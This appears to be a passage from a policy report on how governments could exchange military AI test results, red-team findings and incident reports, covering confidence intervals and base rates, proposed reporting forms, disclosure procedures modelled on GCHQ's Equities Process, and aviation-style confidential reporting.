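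An army can also offer some access without handing over software or data. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a testing programme that keeps its test data hidden from the developers whose models it scores. Outside experts can contribute their own data and learn how leading models performed on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An army could similarly test its system on sealed images from an ally and return only the score. It would have to limit the number of test rounds, because someone who can submit thousands of slightly altered images can gradually map the system's weak points.

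### What 970 correct answers out of 1,000 show

A score from a test on 1,000 images has a margin of error because the images are only a sample. The standard error of a 97% score is √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 95.9% to 98.1%. If testers repeated the test many times with new images from the same source, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the system's true accuracy.

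"True accuracy" can mean two things. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. If the recognition system always gives the same answer to the same image, its accuracy on these 1,000 images is exactly 97% and needs no interval. The interval is for accuracy on the larger population, and it assumes that the images are close to a random sample of that population. If the 1,000 images are frames from ten films of the same convoy, the real uncertainty is much larger than the interval shows.

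The figure of 970 also does not show what kind of mistakes the system made. If the test contained 100 military vehicles and 900 other objects, and all 30 errors were missed military vehicles, the system found only 70% of the military vehicles. Two further measures separate missed vehicles from false alarms. Sensitivity (which the guidebook calls recall) is the share of military vehicles that the system catches, and specificity is the share of other objects that it correctly ignores.

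Now suppose that the test had 500 images of each kind and the system made 15 mistakes on each. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 97%, which sounds reassuring. But the army flies its drone over a region where only one object in 100 is a military vehicle. Out of 10,000 objects, it can expect this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military vehicles | 97 | 3 | 100 |
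| Other objects | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 394 | 9,606 | 10,000 |

Only 97 of the 394 alerts, about a quarter, are correct. In the test, which used equal numbers of military and civilian objects, 97% of alerts were correct. The system's error rates are the same as in the test, but there are now so many civilian objects that wrongly flagging 3% of them produces more false alerts than correct ones.

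Accuracy can be even more misleading. A program that never raised an alert would classify 9,900 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Its accuracy would be 99%, higher than the real system's, even though it found nothing. The Department of Defense guidebook illustrates the same problem with a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

The margin of error also matters more here. With 500 civilian images in the test, the interval for specificity runs from about 95.5% to 98.5%. About 18% of alerts in the region would be correct at the low end, and about 40% at the high end. To estimate how much work false alarms will create for its analysts, a ministry would need a much larger test on civilian objects.

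A perfect record has limits as well. Suppose the system has an automatic cut-off that worked in all 300 trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. (The shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.)

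All these calculations assume that conditions in the field resemble those in the test, and they may not. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a general described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program estimated its own success rate at 90%, so it gave no warning of the problem. A confidence interval calculated from the first sensor's images would not have predicted the drop either, because it accounts only for random sampling variation within one set of conditions.

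A recipient can interpret a test score only if the sender includes the number of right and wrong answers for each kind of object, the test conditions and the source of the images. The recipient also needs to know how common the targets are where it plans to use the system. It may have to supply that figure itself, because a recipient in another region will see a different mix of vehicles.

### Why results from two states may not be comparable

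Suppose two armies buy the same recognition software, which scores how closely each image resembles a military vehicle. Each army chooses the score above which the software raises an alert. Army A sets a low threshold, so its software catches 99% of military vehicles but wrongly flags 10% of other objects. Army B sets a high threshold, so its software catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%. On a test with 500 images of military vehicles and 500 of other objects, both armies would report 94.5% accuracy. In a region where one in 100 objects is a military vehicle, about one in eleven of A's alerts would be right, compared with nearly half of B's.

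Differences in test data are harder to spot. If one army tests on clear photographs from its own range and another on blurred frames from a war, the second may report a lower score even though its system is better. Callahan gives the example of a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. A test set with many such trucks is far harder than one with tanks and buses.

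Test results for planning tools can depend even on which country the scenario names. Callahan describes a project by Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies that gave language models foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. The models recommended escalation more readily for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India. If a British and an Indian ministry tested the same model, each with its own country as the main actor, they might reach different conclusions about how cautious it is.

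Results also depend on whether a report covers the software alone or the software with an analyst who checks each alert, since a skilled analyst can remove many of the 297 false alerts. There is no standard way to score such teams yet. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the available models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as not yet comprehensive or mature.

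The software version matters because developers keep retraining the models. Two armies that report on "the same system" a few months apart may have tested different software. Even unchanged software can get worse as the world around it changes, which engineers call drift. This can happen, for instance, when an enemy repaints its vehicles.

Differences in terminology can make shared test results hard to interpret. Afina and Mannsperger, in *Benchmark II*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguish three kinds of test that are not interchangeable. Reliability tests check whether a system performs as claimed, robustness tests check how it copes with inputs unlike its training data, and security tests check its resistance to deliberate attack. A ministry that has done only reliability tests might tell its partners that the system has "passed validation". Afina and Mannsperger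 also note that there is no agreed definition of an AI system's life cycle, so two governments that promise to test "across the life cycle" may have different phases in mind.

Standards bodies have not settled the terms either. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, see missing definitions and unreliable data as a bigger obstacle to governing military AI than advanced weapons. That may be an overstatement, since governments that agreed on every definition could still refuse to share anything. But governments that are willing to share could agree on a glossary early and with little effort.

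Agreeing on what counts as AI is harder. CNAS suggests that the Pentagon identify systems by the features that make them hard to test, instead of by a comprehensive definition. An exchange could do the same, for example by covering any system that learned its behaviour from data. CNAS also warns of "hidden AI", AI components that users and testers do not know about, and recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose them.

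Civilian testing shows how much results can differ without common rules. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported results, so nobody could compare them with another party's. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These are mostly public tests with public questions. Results from armies that use secret images and their own scoring rules will probably be harder to compare, although armies may document their tests better for internal use.

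Governments have begun to write common rules for civilian AI. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out shared practice for the network's members, nine states and the European Union. It advises testers to always use the same scoring criteria when they compare models, and to record what they changed between runs, why, and how this affected the result. All nine states except the United States have also endorsed the A Coruña declaration, so much of the expertise is already inside governments that might join a military exchange. However, the advice covers automated tests of language models and would need a good deal of adaptation for testing a drone camera.

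### The minimum fields of a reporting form

A common form would solve part of the comparability problem if people filled it in. Reuel and colleagues observe that checklists that evaluators must fill in entirely by hand have not been widely adopted, and they designed their own format so that a partly completed record is still useful. A military form should be short so that people will complete it. The form proposed below draws on the guidebook and the problems described above, with entries for the fictional recognition system.

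| Field | Example entry | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and version | System K, version 2.3 | Ties the result to one piece of software; an agreed code can replace a secret name |
| Defined use | Alerts an analyst to military vehicles seen from a drone | A good score for one use may be worthless for another |
| Stage of testing | Model alone, without analyst | Stops readers from taking a laboratory score for a field score |
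| Test conditions | Daylight, summer, farmland, 300–1,000 m, no jamming; all live images | Lets a partner judge whether its own conditions are similar |
| Test data | 500 images of each kind; none synthetic; developer had not seen them | Software can score too well on images it met in training |
| Threshold and scoring rule | Alert above 0.6; half-hidden vehicles count | The same software gives different results at another setting |
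| Results as counts | 485 found, 15 missed; 15 false alarms, 485 correctly ignored | Readers can work out any measure and its margin of error |
| Worst results | 71% found when trees cover part of the vehicle | An average can hide a dangerous weakness |
| Known limits | Never tested in snow or at night | Separates what works from what nobody has tried |
| Tester and number of tests | Army test centre; three tests of this version, all reported | Shows who had an interest in the result and whether the sender picked the best one |
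| Date and reason to retest | March 2026; retest after any change of model, camera or region | Tells readers when to stop relying on the result |

An ally with a security agreement could receive the full form, and a wider group could receive a version without the worst results and some of the conditions. The form should therefore let a sender mark any field as "withheld" or "not known", because a blank could mean either. A ministry that withholds its winter results has probably tested the system in winter, but one that has no winter results should not deploy the system in cold regions.

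Some ministries will often have to write "not known". According to the Department of Defense guidebook, even the Pentagon cannot always examine the model inside a system it buys, and testers then have to rely on how the whole system behaves. A state that imports its equipment is in an even weaker position. The best time to fix this is before signing the purchase contract, which can give the buyer a right to the test data and permission to share results with named partners. Suppliers have little reason to grant either once the contract is signed.

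### How reporting goes wrong

Selective reporting is the hardest problem to notice, because every number in the report may be correct. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and its owner runs twenty separate tests of 100 images each. The chance that at least one of the twenty will score 99% or more by luck is slightly better than even. If the owner reports only that test, a partner will believe the system makes about one mistake in 100, when it makes five.

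Readers should be suspicious if reports omit the number of tests, change the test set from year to year without explanation, or give detailed results for summer but never for winter. A long run of reports with no bad news should raise suspicion too, since machine-learning systems nearly always fail somewhere. Developers also disclose less than outside testers. When Reuel and colleagues compared reports on the same results, outside testers had provided 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and developers had provided none. This evidence is civilian and both figures are poor, but the difference is a reason to ask who ran the test.

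Outdated results are easier to catch than drift because either the version on the form differs from the one in the field or the test predates the last update. With drift, the version number stays the same while performance falls. The model practices therefore call for testing before every move to a different operational environment, and a partner can ask whether such a test took place. If an operator sees far more false alerts than expected from the results on the form, that is evidence of drift or of a test that never resembled field conditions.

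The most common fault, and the easiest to recognise, is a score reported without the test conditions. The report gives a percentage but not how many images it covers or what they showed. The sender may not be hiding anything, since the person who wrote the report may have copied the figure from a supplier's brochure and know no more than the reader. The recipient should return the form with the empty fields marked and leave the figure out of its own planning until they are filled in.

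A ministry could invent plausible numbers for every field without showing any of these signs, so only verification can establish whether a reported result is true.

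## Sharing red-team findings and incident reports

Red-team findings can help an opponent more than test scores can, because they show how to make a system fail rather than how often it fails. Suppose an opponent learns that System K, the fictional recognition system described above, misses 3% of military vehicles. The opponent gains little from that figure because it doesn't help them choose which vehicles the system will miss, whereas the red team's notes would.

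A finding may also apply to more systems than the one tested. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can adapt one general-purpose "base model" to very different jobs. Two armies may therefore unknowingly own systems built on the same commercial base model. A weakness in that model, or in a shared set of training images, may carry over to both systems. It may also disappear when a developer adapts the model, so each owner has to test its own system. The army that discovers the weakness has a good reason to warn the other, but if the warning leaks, both are in danger.

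### Deciding whether to share a finding

Governments already make a similar choice about ordinary software. When GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovers a flaw in a common product, it can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. GCHQ decides through its Equities Process, and keeps a flaw secret only if doing so has a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). IPCO is the independent body that oversees these decisions, and its role has had a statutory basis since December 2022.

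Ian Levy, technical director of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, described disclosure as the default in ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. He said exceptions could be made if there was an overriding intelligence case for secrecy or if disclosure could make the product's users less safe. The second exception will often apply to military AI.

A defence ministry could adapt this procedure for red-team findings in four steps:

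1. Find out who else may have the weakness. The ministry traces the base model and the training data to their suppliers, and asks which partners use the same ones. If no partner does, and none relies on the system in joint operations, there is little reason to share.
2. Find out whether a fix exists. This could be a new version of the software or just an operating rule, such as having an analyst watch the full video. Partners can often follow a rule without knowing the reason for it, so the ministry can send the rule immediately.
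3. Work out who could misuse the finding. This depends on how much skill it takes, whether opponents have probably discovered it already, and how much harm they could do with it. A flaw that makes a supply program order too many tyres is much less dangerous than one that hides a missile launcher.
4. Ask what the partner needs in order to act. A partner that can only switch the system off needs the version number. One that can test its own model needs the test conditions and perhaps the images.

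In the third step, the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the finding, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three recipients and about 61% with the Political Declaration's 47 early endorsers.

The ministry should record its reasons and set a date to review the decision, because a finding that is too dangerous to release now may be nearly harmless once the flaw is fixed.

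The software industry's approach to reporting flaws fits military AI imperfectly. A software maker can usually repair a flaw and send every customer an update, but a foreign ministry that learns of a weakness in a shared base model usually has to wait for the supplier to fix it. The supplier should therefore normally receive the finding too. Even then, the supplier may have to retrain and retest the model, and some systems in the field may be hard to update.

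Attackers are getting faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that half of the exploited software flaws had their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier. Attackers still ignore most flaws. Of 1,061 that people found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026, only 14 had confirmed attacks. That probably should not reassure an army much, because its opponents have a much stronger motive than the average criminal to study a published weakness.

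The default should probably differ as well. Keeping a web browser flaw secret leaves the government's own citizens at risk. A weakness in a targeting system mainly endangers the forces that use it and the civilians near its targets, and the public can do little to protect itself. It would be sensible to tell partners who may have the same weakness, but not the public until there is a fix.

A ministry also has less freedom with findings it receives from others. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the American and British procedures each exempt flaws the other country has shared, so neither government considers disclosing them. This exemption resembles the rule on third countries in security agreements. It makes allies more willing to share, but a third state with the same weakness may never hear about it.

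### Three ways to write up the same finding

The ministry can choose between a general warning, a notice after repair and a full report. The table compares them.

| Format | Who gets it, and when | What recipients can do | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General warning: the class of weakness, without the method | All endorsing states, at once | Check their own systems; add human checks | May be too vague to act on |
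| Notice after repair | All users, perhaps the public, once a fixed version is in service | Update their software | Comes late; draws attention to anyone who has not updated |
| Full report | Named people in named ministries, as soon as possible | Repeat the test; check that a repair works | A single leak gives an opponent the method |

Suppose that in April 2026 a red team finds that a certain change to a vehicle's appearance makes System K miss it. The general warning could read:

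> Image-recognition systems built on commercial models may miss vehicles whose appearance someone has deliberately changed. Owners of these systems should test for this. Until they have, analysts should not treat the lack of an alert as a sign that an area is clear.

The notice after repair could read:

> System K version 2.3 missed many vehicles after testers changed their appearance. Version 2.4, in service since 15 June 2026, fixes most of this problem. In the same test, misses fell from 124 in 200 to 9 in 200. Users of version 2.3 should update now and have an analyst watch the full video until they do.

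The full report could read:

> SECRET. This report is for two named officers in each of two allied ministries. System K version 2.3 missed 6 of 200 vehicles. After a red team changed the vehicles' appearance, it missed 124 of the same 200. Annex A describes the change, Annex B contains the images, and Annex C gives the settings for repeating the test. The base model comes from Supplier S, which received this report on 20 April. We ask you to test any system that uses the same model, to reply by 15 May, and not to pass this report on without our consent.

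Most of the danger is in the annexes, and only a partner that can repeat the test needs them. The ministry could use more than one format, sending the full report in April, the general warning a few days later and the notice in June.

The United States and Britain handled a finding about encryption in roughly this way in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption methods in current use. The agencies did not describe the discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster to newer encryption and listed several older methods to remove, without saying that anyone had broken them. Operators could follow this advice without learning what the weakness was. *UK cyber agency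 confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC had already heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

The public warning was too vague for outsiders to tell whether it referred to research on a different kind of encryption, which the AI company Anthropic had published two days earlier. The NCSC cleared this up a day later. A general warning should therefore contain enough detail to distinguish it from other news. The agencies also had replacement encryption methods available, whereas an army that warns its partners about a base model may have no better model to recommend.

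### What a 2023 workshop proposed, and what followed

The idea of sharing such findings between states is several years old. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop about foundation models. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, invited people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Their list of possible measures included crisis hotlines, incident sharing and joint red-teaming.

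Participants suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models. It would resemble the public databases of AI incidents, which at the time consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. The proceedings also cite an earlier proposal by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on military systems, especially at sea and in the air. Such an agreement would make it easier to tell a drone malfunction from a deliberate attack.

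The proceedings point to Locked Shields, an annual cyber defence exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, as an example for joint red-teaming. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. Red-teaming a foundation model often takes little knowledge of machine learning, so states with few engineers could take part.

Some of these ideas were tried later in 2023, when several AI companies and the White House let visitors to the hacker conference DefCon red-team the companies' models. In March 2024, as endorsing states prepared for their first meeting in Washington, Shoker and colleagues proposed that the states exchange red-team insights and evaluation results, with help from the new American and British AI safety institutes. The states would exchange the red team's prompts only later, if they came to trust each other enough.

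Shoker and colleagues argue that red-team results can show what a model does with less risk of revealing how its developers built it. That is a reasonable response to companies worried about their designs, but it does little to make military findings safer to share, because an opponent can exploit a weakness without knowing anything about the design.

The US–China channel for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, resembles the hotlines the workshop proposed. The encryption case shows that AI companies will report dangerous findings to a government, and that the government may tell an ally. Neither is a regular exchange of military red-team findings. If close allies have one, they probably keep it secret.

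The workshop left open what should count as an incident, why anyone would take part, and how to ensure accurate reports while respecting intellectual property. Anyone setting up a military exchange has to answer the same questions.

### What belongs in an incident report

Incident reports also cover near misses. In a study for the Pentagon, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) describe these as events that could have had serious consequences for people or property but had few or none. The American armed forces already collect such reports on subjects such as bird strikes and Navy cranes.

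Near misses can reveal problems that tests overlook, because testers can only test the situations they think of. Suppose that during an exercise System K marks a civilian bus as a military vehicle. The analyst, eleven hours into a shift, accepts the alert without opening the video, and the artillery prepares to fire. An observer on the ground sees the bus and stops them. A test of the software alone would have recorded only a false alarm. The near miss also shows that a tired analyst may not catch it, and testers can include that situation in their next trial.

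Near-miss reports can't replace tests because they do not show how often something goes wrong. Ten reports could come from 100 flights or from 10,000, and nobody knows how many other near misses went unreported.

A report also has to record what people saw and did. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker and ten sailors died. Shoker and colleagues attribute the accident to new touchscreen controls combined with the crew's confusion about the settings. A form that recorded only software malfunctions could have missed the cause.

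The proposed form below is filled in for the near miss with the bus. Its last column lists what a ministry could send to a wide group of endorsing states. Allies with a security agreement could receive more.

| Field | Example entry | Version for the wider group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event and actual harm | Civilian bus marked as a military vehicle; artillery stopped before firing; nobody hurt | In full |
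| Possible harm | Deaths of up to 30 passengers | In full |
| System, version and task | System K, version 2.3; finding vehicles for artillery | "Image recognition on a drone" |
| Conditions | Dusk, light rain, 900 m | "Poor light" |
| Within tested conditions? | No, tests covered daylight only | In full |
| What the system showed | Alert with a score of 0.83; threshold 0.6 | "High-confidence alert" |
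| What people knew and did | Analyst in eleventh hour of shift did not open the video | In full, without names or unit |
| How someone noticed | Observer on the ground saw the bus | In full |
| Signs of interference | None so far; checks continue | Withheld |
| Action taken | Second analyst must confirm alerts at dusk | In full |
| Follow-up | Repeat the test at dusk by 1 September | In full |

If the checks show that an enemy caused the failure, the report contains the same kind of information as a red-team finding, so the ministry should put it through the same four steps before sharing it.

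Common reporting fields matter even within one country. A 2020 commission on American military aviation found that the Army, Navy and Air Force recorded accidents in slightly different ways, which made finding trends across all three needlessly laborious. *Military Aviation Is in a Tailspin*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the finding.

### Protecting people who report

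Aviation has the best evidence on how to get people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

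The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked NASA to run its new confidential reporting system because people would be reluctant to confide in the body that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for clarification. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip with the reporter's name as a receipt, and eventually destroys the original report. If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can correct it, because NASA has no power to order a correction.

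Reporters also get some protection from punishment. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) rules out using the reports in enforcement, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The FAA can still learn of a violation from another source, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
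- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The system began with about 400 reports a month and now usually receives more than 10,000. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and sent out more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. A military version would need people to read many reports that lead to no alert.

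These figures are good evidence that people will report if they feel safe. They do not measure danger or show how many accidents the system has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall is not evidence that pilots became more careful. An army that reports more incidents than its neighbour may just be more honest, so an exchange should not rank states by the number of reports they file.

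Military personnel need similar protection, ideally from an office outside their own chain of command. American military aircrews have been submitting fewer reports to a voluntary safety programme. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) urges commanders to assure crews that the system accepts honest mistakes, which suggests that some crews may doubt it.

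States need protection too, but removing names is less effective for them. If only one navy operates a type of drone in the Baltic, any report about that drone identifies its owner. A neutral body could collect reports from several states and publish only the patterns. The states would also have to agree not to use each other's reports as evidence of broken promises. That protection should have limits, as it does in aviation. If an incident may have been a war crime, it should go to investigators.

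### Why armed forces keep failures to themselves

Armed forces have reasons to hide a failure. An opponent could learn from it, an officer could lose a promotion, and parliament could cut the system's budget. A government that hopes to export the system also has a commercial reason to hide its failures. Fear of blame can also stop messages that both sides need in a crisis. In February 2023, China's military refused a hotline call about its balloon over the United States, and one researcher cited by Shoker and colleagues attributed the refusal partly to a wish to avoid blame.

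Secrecy also creates problems between rivals. Shoker and colleagues argue that a state's claim that an accident was a malfunction is more believable if the state has already disclosed a weakness. A government that has never admitted a fault will find it harder to convince a rival that its drone crossed the border by mistake.

Armed forces may also fail to share information because nobody has the job of sending it. The American Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force all fly Osprey aircraft. Four Osprey accidents killed 20 service members between 2022 and late 2025. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that the services did not proactively share hazard and accident reports with each other's Osprey units. They also went five years without a joint conference on flying the aircraft and handling emergencies. The Pentagon agreed with the audit's five recommendations, but all were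 still open in July 2026.

The three services belong to the same country and fly the same aircraft, so they had much less reason for secrecy than two foreign ministries would. An agreement between states will probably achieve little unless each ministry names someone to send the reports and someone to pass incoming ones to the units that need them.

### When the finding belongs to a company

A ministry may want to share a finding but lack the right to. If the supplier's own staff did the red-teaming, the results may be a trade secret. If the ministry did it on licensed software, the licence may forbid passing the results to anyone else. The supplier may also control the logs of an incident. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep bad results from foreign governments, some of which are potential customers.

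Export controls can prevent a company from sharing red-team findings even when it wants to. American rules restrict sharing information about certain military and dual-use technologies with foreigners. According to Shoker and colleagues, many AI companies avoid the problem by testing their models only on information that the rules do not cover. Red-teaming a targeting system without controlled information would be difficult, so a ministry should ask about licences before it needs to send an urgent warning.

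The supplier can also be the best route for a warning, because it knows who its customers are and the ministry may not. It can tell every army that uses the same base model without revealing which army found the weakness. A purchase contract should therefore:

- allow the buyer to red-team the system and keep the results;
- include red-team findings and incident reports in the buyer's permission to share test results;
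- give the buyer access to the system's logs after an incident;
- require the supplier to name the base model and warn the buyer about weaknesses that other customers find.

These terms matter most for states that import their systems. Arguello argues in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* that the urgent task for most states will be to buy and operate military AI without becoming dependent on the supplier, rather than to develop advanced systems of their own. The policy brief builds on her remarks at the Geneva exchanges in June 2026. A small buyer may not have the bargaining power to get all four terms, but several small buyers of the same system could ask for them together.

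For a contract already in force, the ministry can ask the supplier for permission to share a particular finding. If the supplier refuses, the ministry may still be able to send its partners an operating rule, such as having a second analyst confirm alerts at dusk. The rule is the ministry's own advice and need not contain the supplier's data, though a lawyer should check the contract first.

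## Reports, contact points and working groups

A warning about System K is useful only if someone in the receiving ministry opens it and knows whom to tell. Test forms and incident reports also need an address and a date. Governments have long handled this kind of traffic with four simple arrangements, none of which needs inspectors or much money. The last two columns of the table are partly inferences from the schemes described below. (A "return" is a form that a state fills in and sends at fixed intervals.)

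| Arrangement | How it works | Who runs it | Main costs | How it decays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working group | Officials from several states meet to work on one subject, such as testing | One or two lead states | Travel; staff time in the lead states | The lead state loses interest and nobody calls the next meeting |
| Regular return | Every state answers the same questions, usually once a year | A small secretariat | Staff time in every ministry; translation | States stop filing, or copy last year's answers |
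| Notification | A state sends a notice before or after a certain kind of event | A contact office, open day and night if the notices are urgent | Duty officers | Notices come late, or only for harmless events |
| Contact list | Each state names an office or person whom others can reach | A host state or a UN office | Very little | People change jobs and the list goes out of date |

### The Political Declaration's working groups

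The states behind the Political Declaration chose working groups. In March 2024 they held a two-day meeting outside Washington, attended by more than 150 people. Of the 54 governments that had endorsed the text by then, 46 took part, and another 14 came as observers. Much of the agenda dealt with the Pentagon's methods, including an online toolkit for responsible AI whose chief designer took questions from delegates. The fullest public account of the meeting is Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, which draws on interviews with two American officials.

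The governments then set up three groups to work out the details over the following year. The letters in the table refer to the measures in the declaration. None of the groups covered measure A, which is about adopting the principles in general.

| Group | Leads | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards (H, I, J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training (E, F, G) |
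| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, unintended bias (B, C, D) |

The assurance group was the natural place to exchange evaluation results. Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense, said the United States had taken on these technical subjects because it had a "particular comparative advantage" in them. Mallory Stewart of the State Department thought the value of the whole process lay in governments discussing their difficulties with each other in private. Officials probably speak more frankly in that setting, but outsiders cannot tell whether a group is still at work.

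The full membership planned to hold a second meeting in 2025, but there seems to be no public record of it. None of the three groups appears to have published a report, and the UN Web TV notice about the endorsing states' expert exchanges doesn't mention the groups. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* stated that the United States had suspended its efforts on the declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states.

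For the working groups, a suspension may have nearly the same effect as termination. The United States had convened the process and co-led the group on testing. The declaration does not forbid Bahrain from calling that group's next meeting, but Bahrain would have to find much of the technical expertise elsewhere. A new group can easily lower this risk if its members agree on the next date and host before they go home and at least two states keep copies of the files.

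### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The UN's exchange reached more states but went into less depth. It began with the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which invited governments to submit written views. The Secretary-General summarised them in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). This takes about as little work as an information exchange can, since a secretariat asks once and publishes one document. But each government chose what to write about, so readers cannot compare the answers side by side.

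The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists 13 sessions in 18 hours. Two one-hour sessions were for exchanging information. States could present their initiatives in the first, and UN bodies, the Red Cross, universities, campaign groups and companies could present theirs in the second. On the first day, the organisers asked delegations to keep their general remarks to three minutes, a pace that would let twenty states speak in an hour.

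Testing came up in a different session, which covered everything from the first idea for a system to its evaluation in 90 minutes. The organisers invited delegations to share good practices, for example in testing reliability and legal compliance, and asked about the limits of such tests, but did not ask for results.

The United States stayed away, and Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, add that Israel and most of the big technology companies in the sector did not actively take part either. Microsoft was an exception, with a speaker in the session on testing. The companies' absence may matter as much as the governments' for an exchange of test information, because suppliers often own the data. Joris and colleagues also found that the official sessions paid little attention to states' duty to regulate these companies, for instance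 through conditions in public procurement.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges. Russia rejected anything binding. Participants did not agree on any measures, though most wanted to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador asked states to use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do next.

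According to Just Security, many states already wanted an open-ended working group (a UN forum that any member state can join) with a narrow task such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new UN process. Russia suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which decides only by consensus and which American objections had kept from meeting formally that year.

The factual summary that UNODA was due to write for the First Committee can't replace reports submitted by individual states, because nobody in Geneva asked every state the same questions.

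### Four schemes with a longer record

Military AI has no regular reporting scheme yet, so the best evidence on how well one might work comes from other fields. The participation figures below are approximate.

| Scheme | What states send | Participation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, since 1987 | Yearly forms on laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and laws | About 70 states a year in the early 2010s; about 100 in 2023, slightly more than half of the parties |
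| UN Register of Conventional Arms, for transfers since 1992 | Yearly figures on imports and exports of major weapons | About 125 states for 2001; about 50 a year in the late 2010s |
| Hague Code of Conduct against missile proliferation, since 2002 | Notices before launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets; a yearly declaration | 93 states at the start, more than 140 today, most of which launch nothing |
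| UN directory of cyber contact points, since 2024 | Names of diplomatic and technical contacts | More than 90 states at the launch; more than 110 a year later |

The first scheme rests on a treaty, an advantage that a military AI exchange would lack. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have all accepted a legal ban on these weapons, meet regularly, and can ask each other about missing forms. The convention has no inspectors, so the forms are one of the few official sources of information about what each party is doing. Even so, for most of the scheme's history, more than half of the parties sent no forms.

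*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines why some states do not take part. Some lack trained staff, but the institute's experts see unwillingness as the bigger and more persistent problem.

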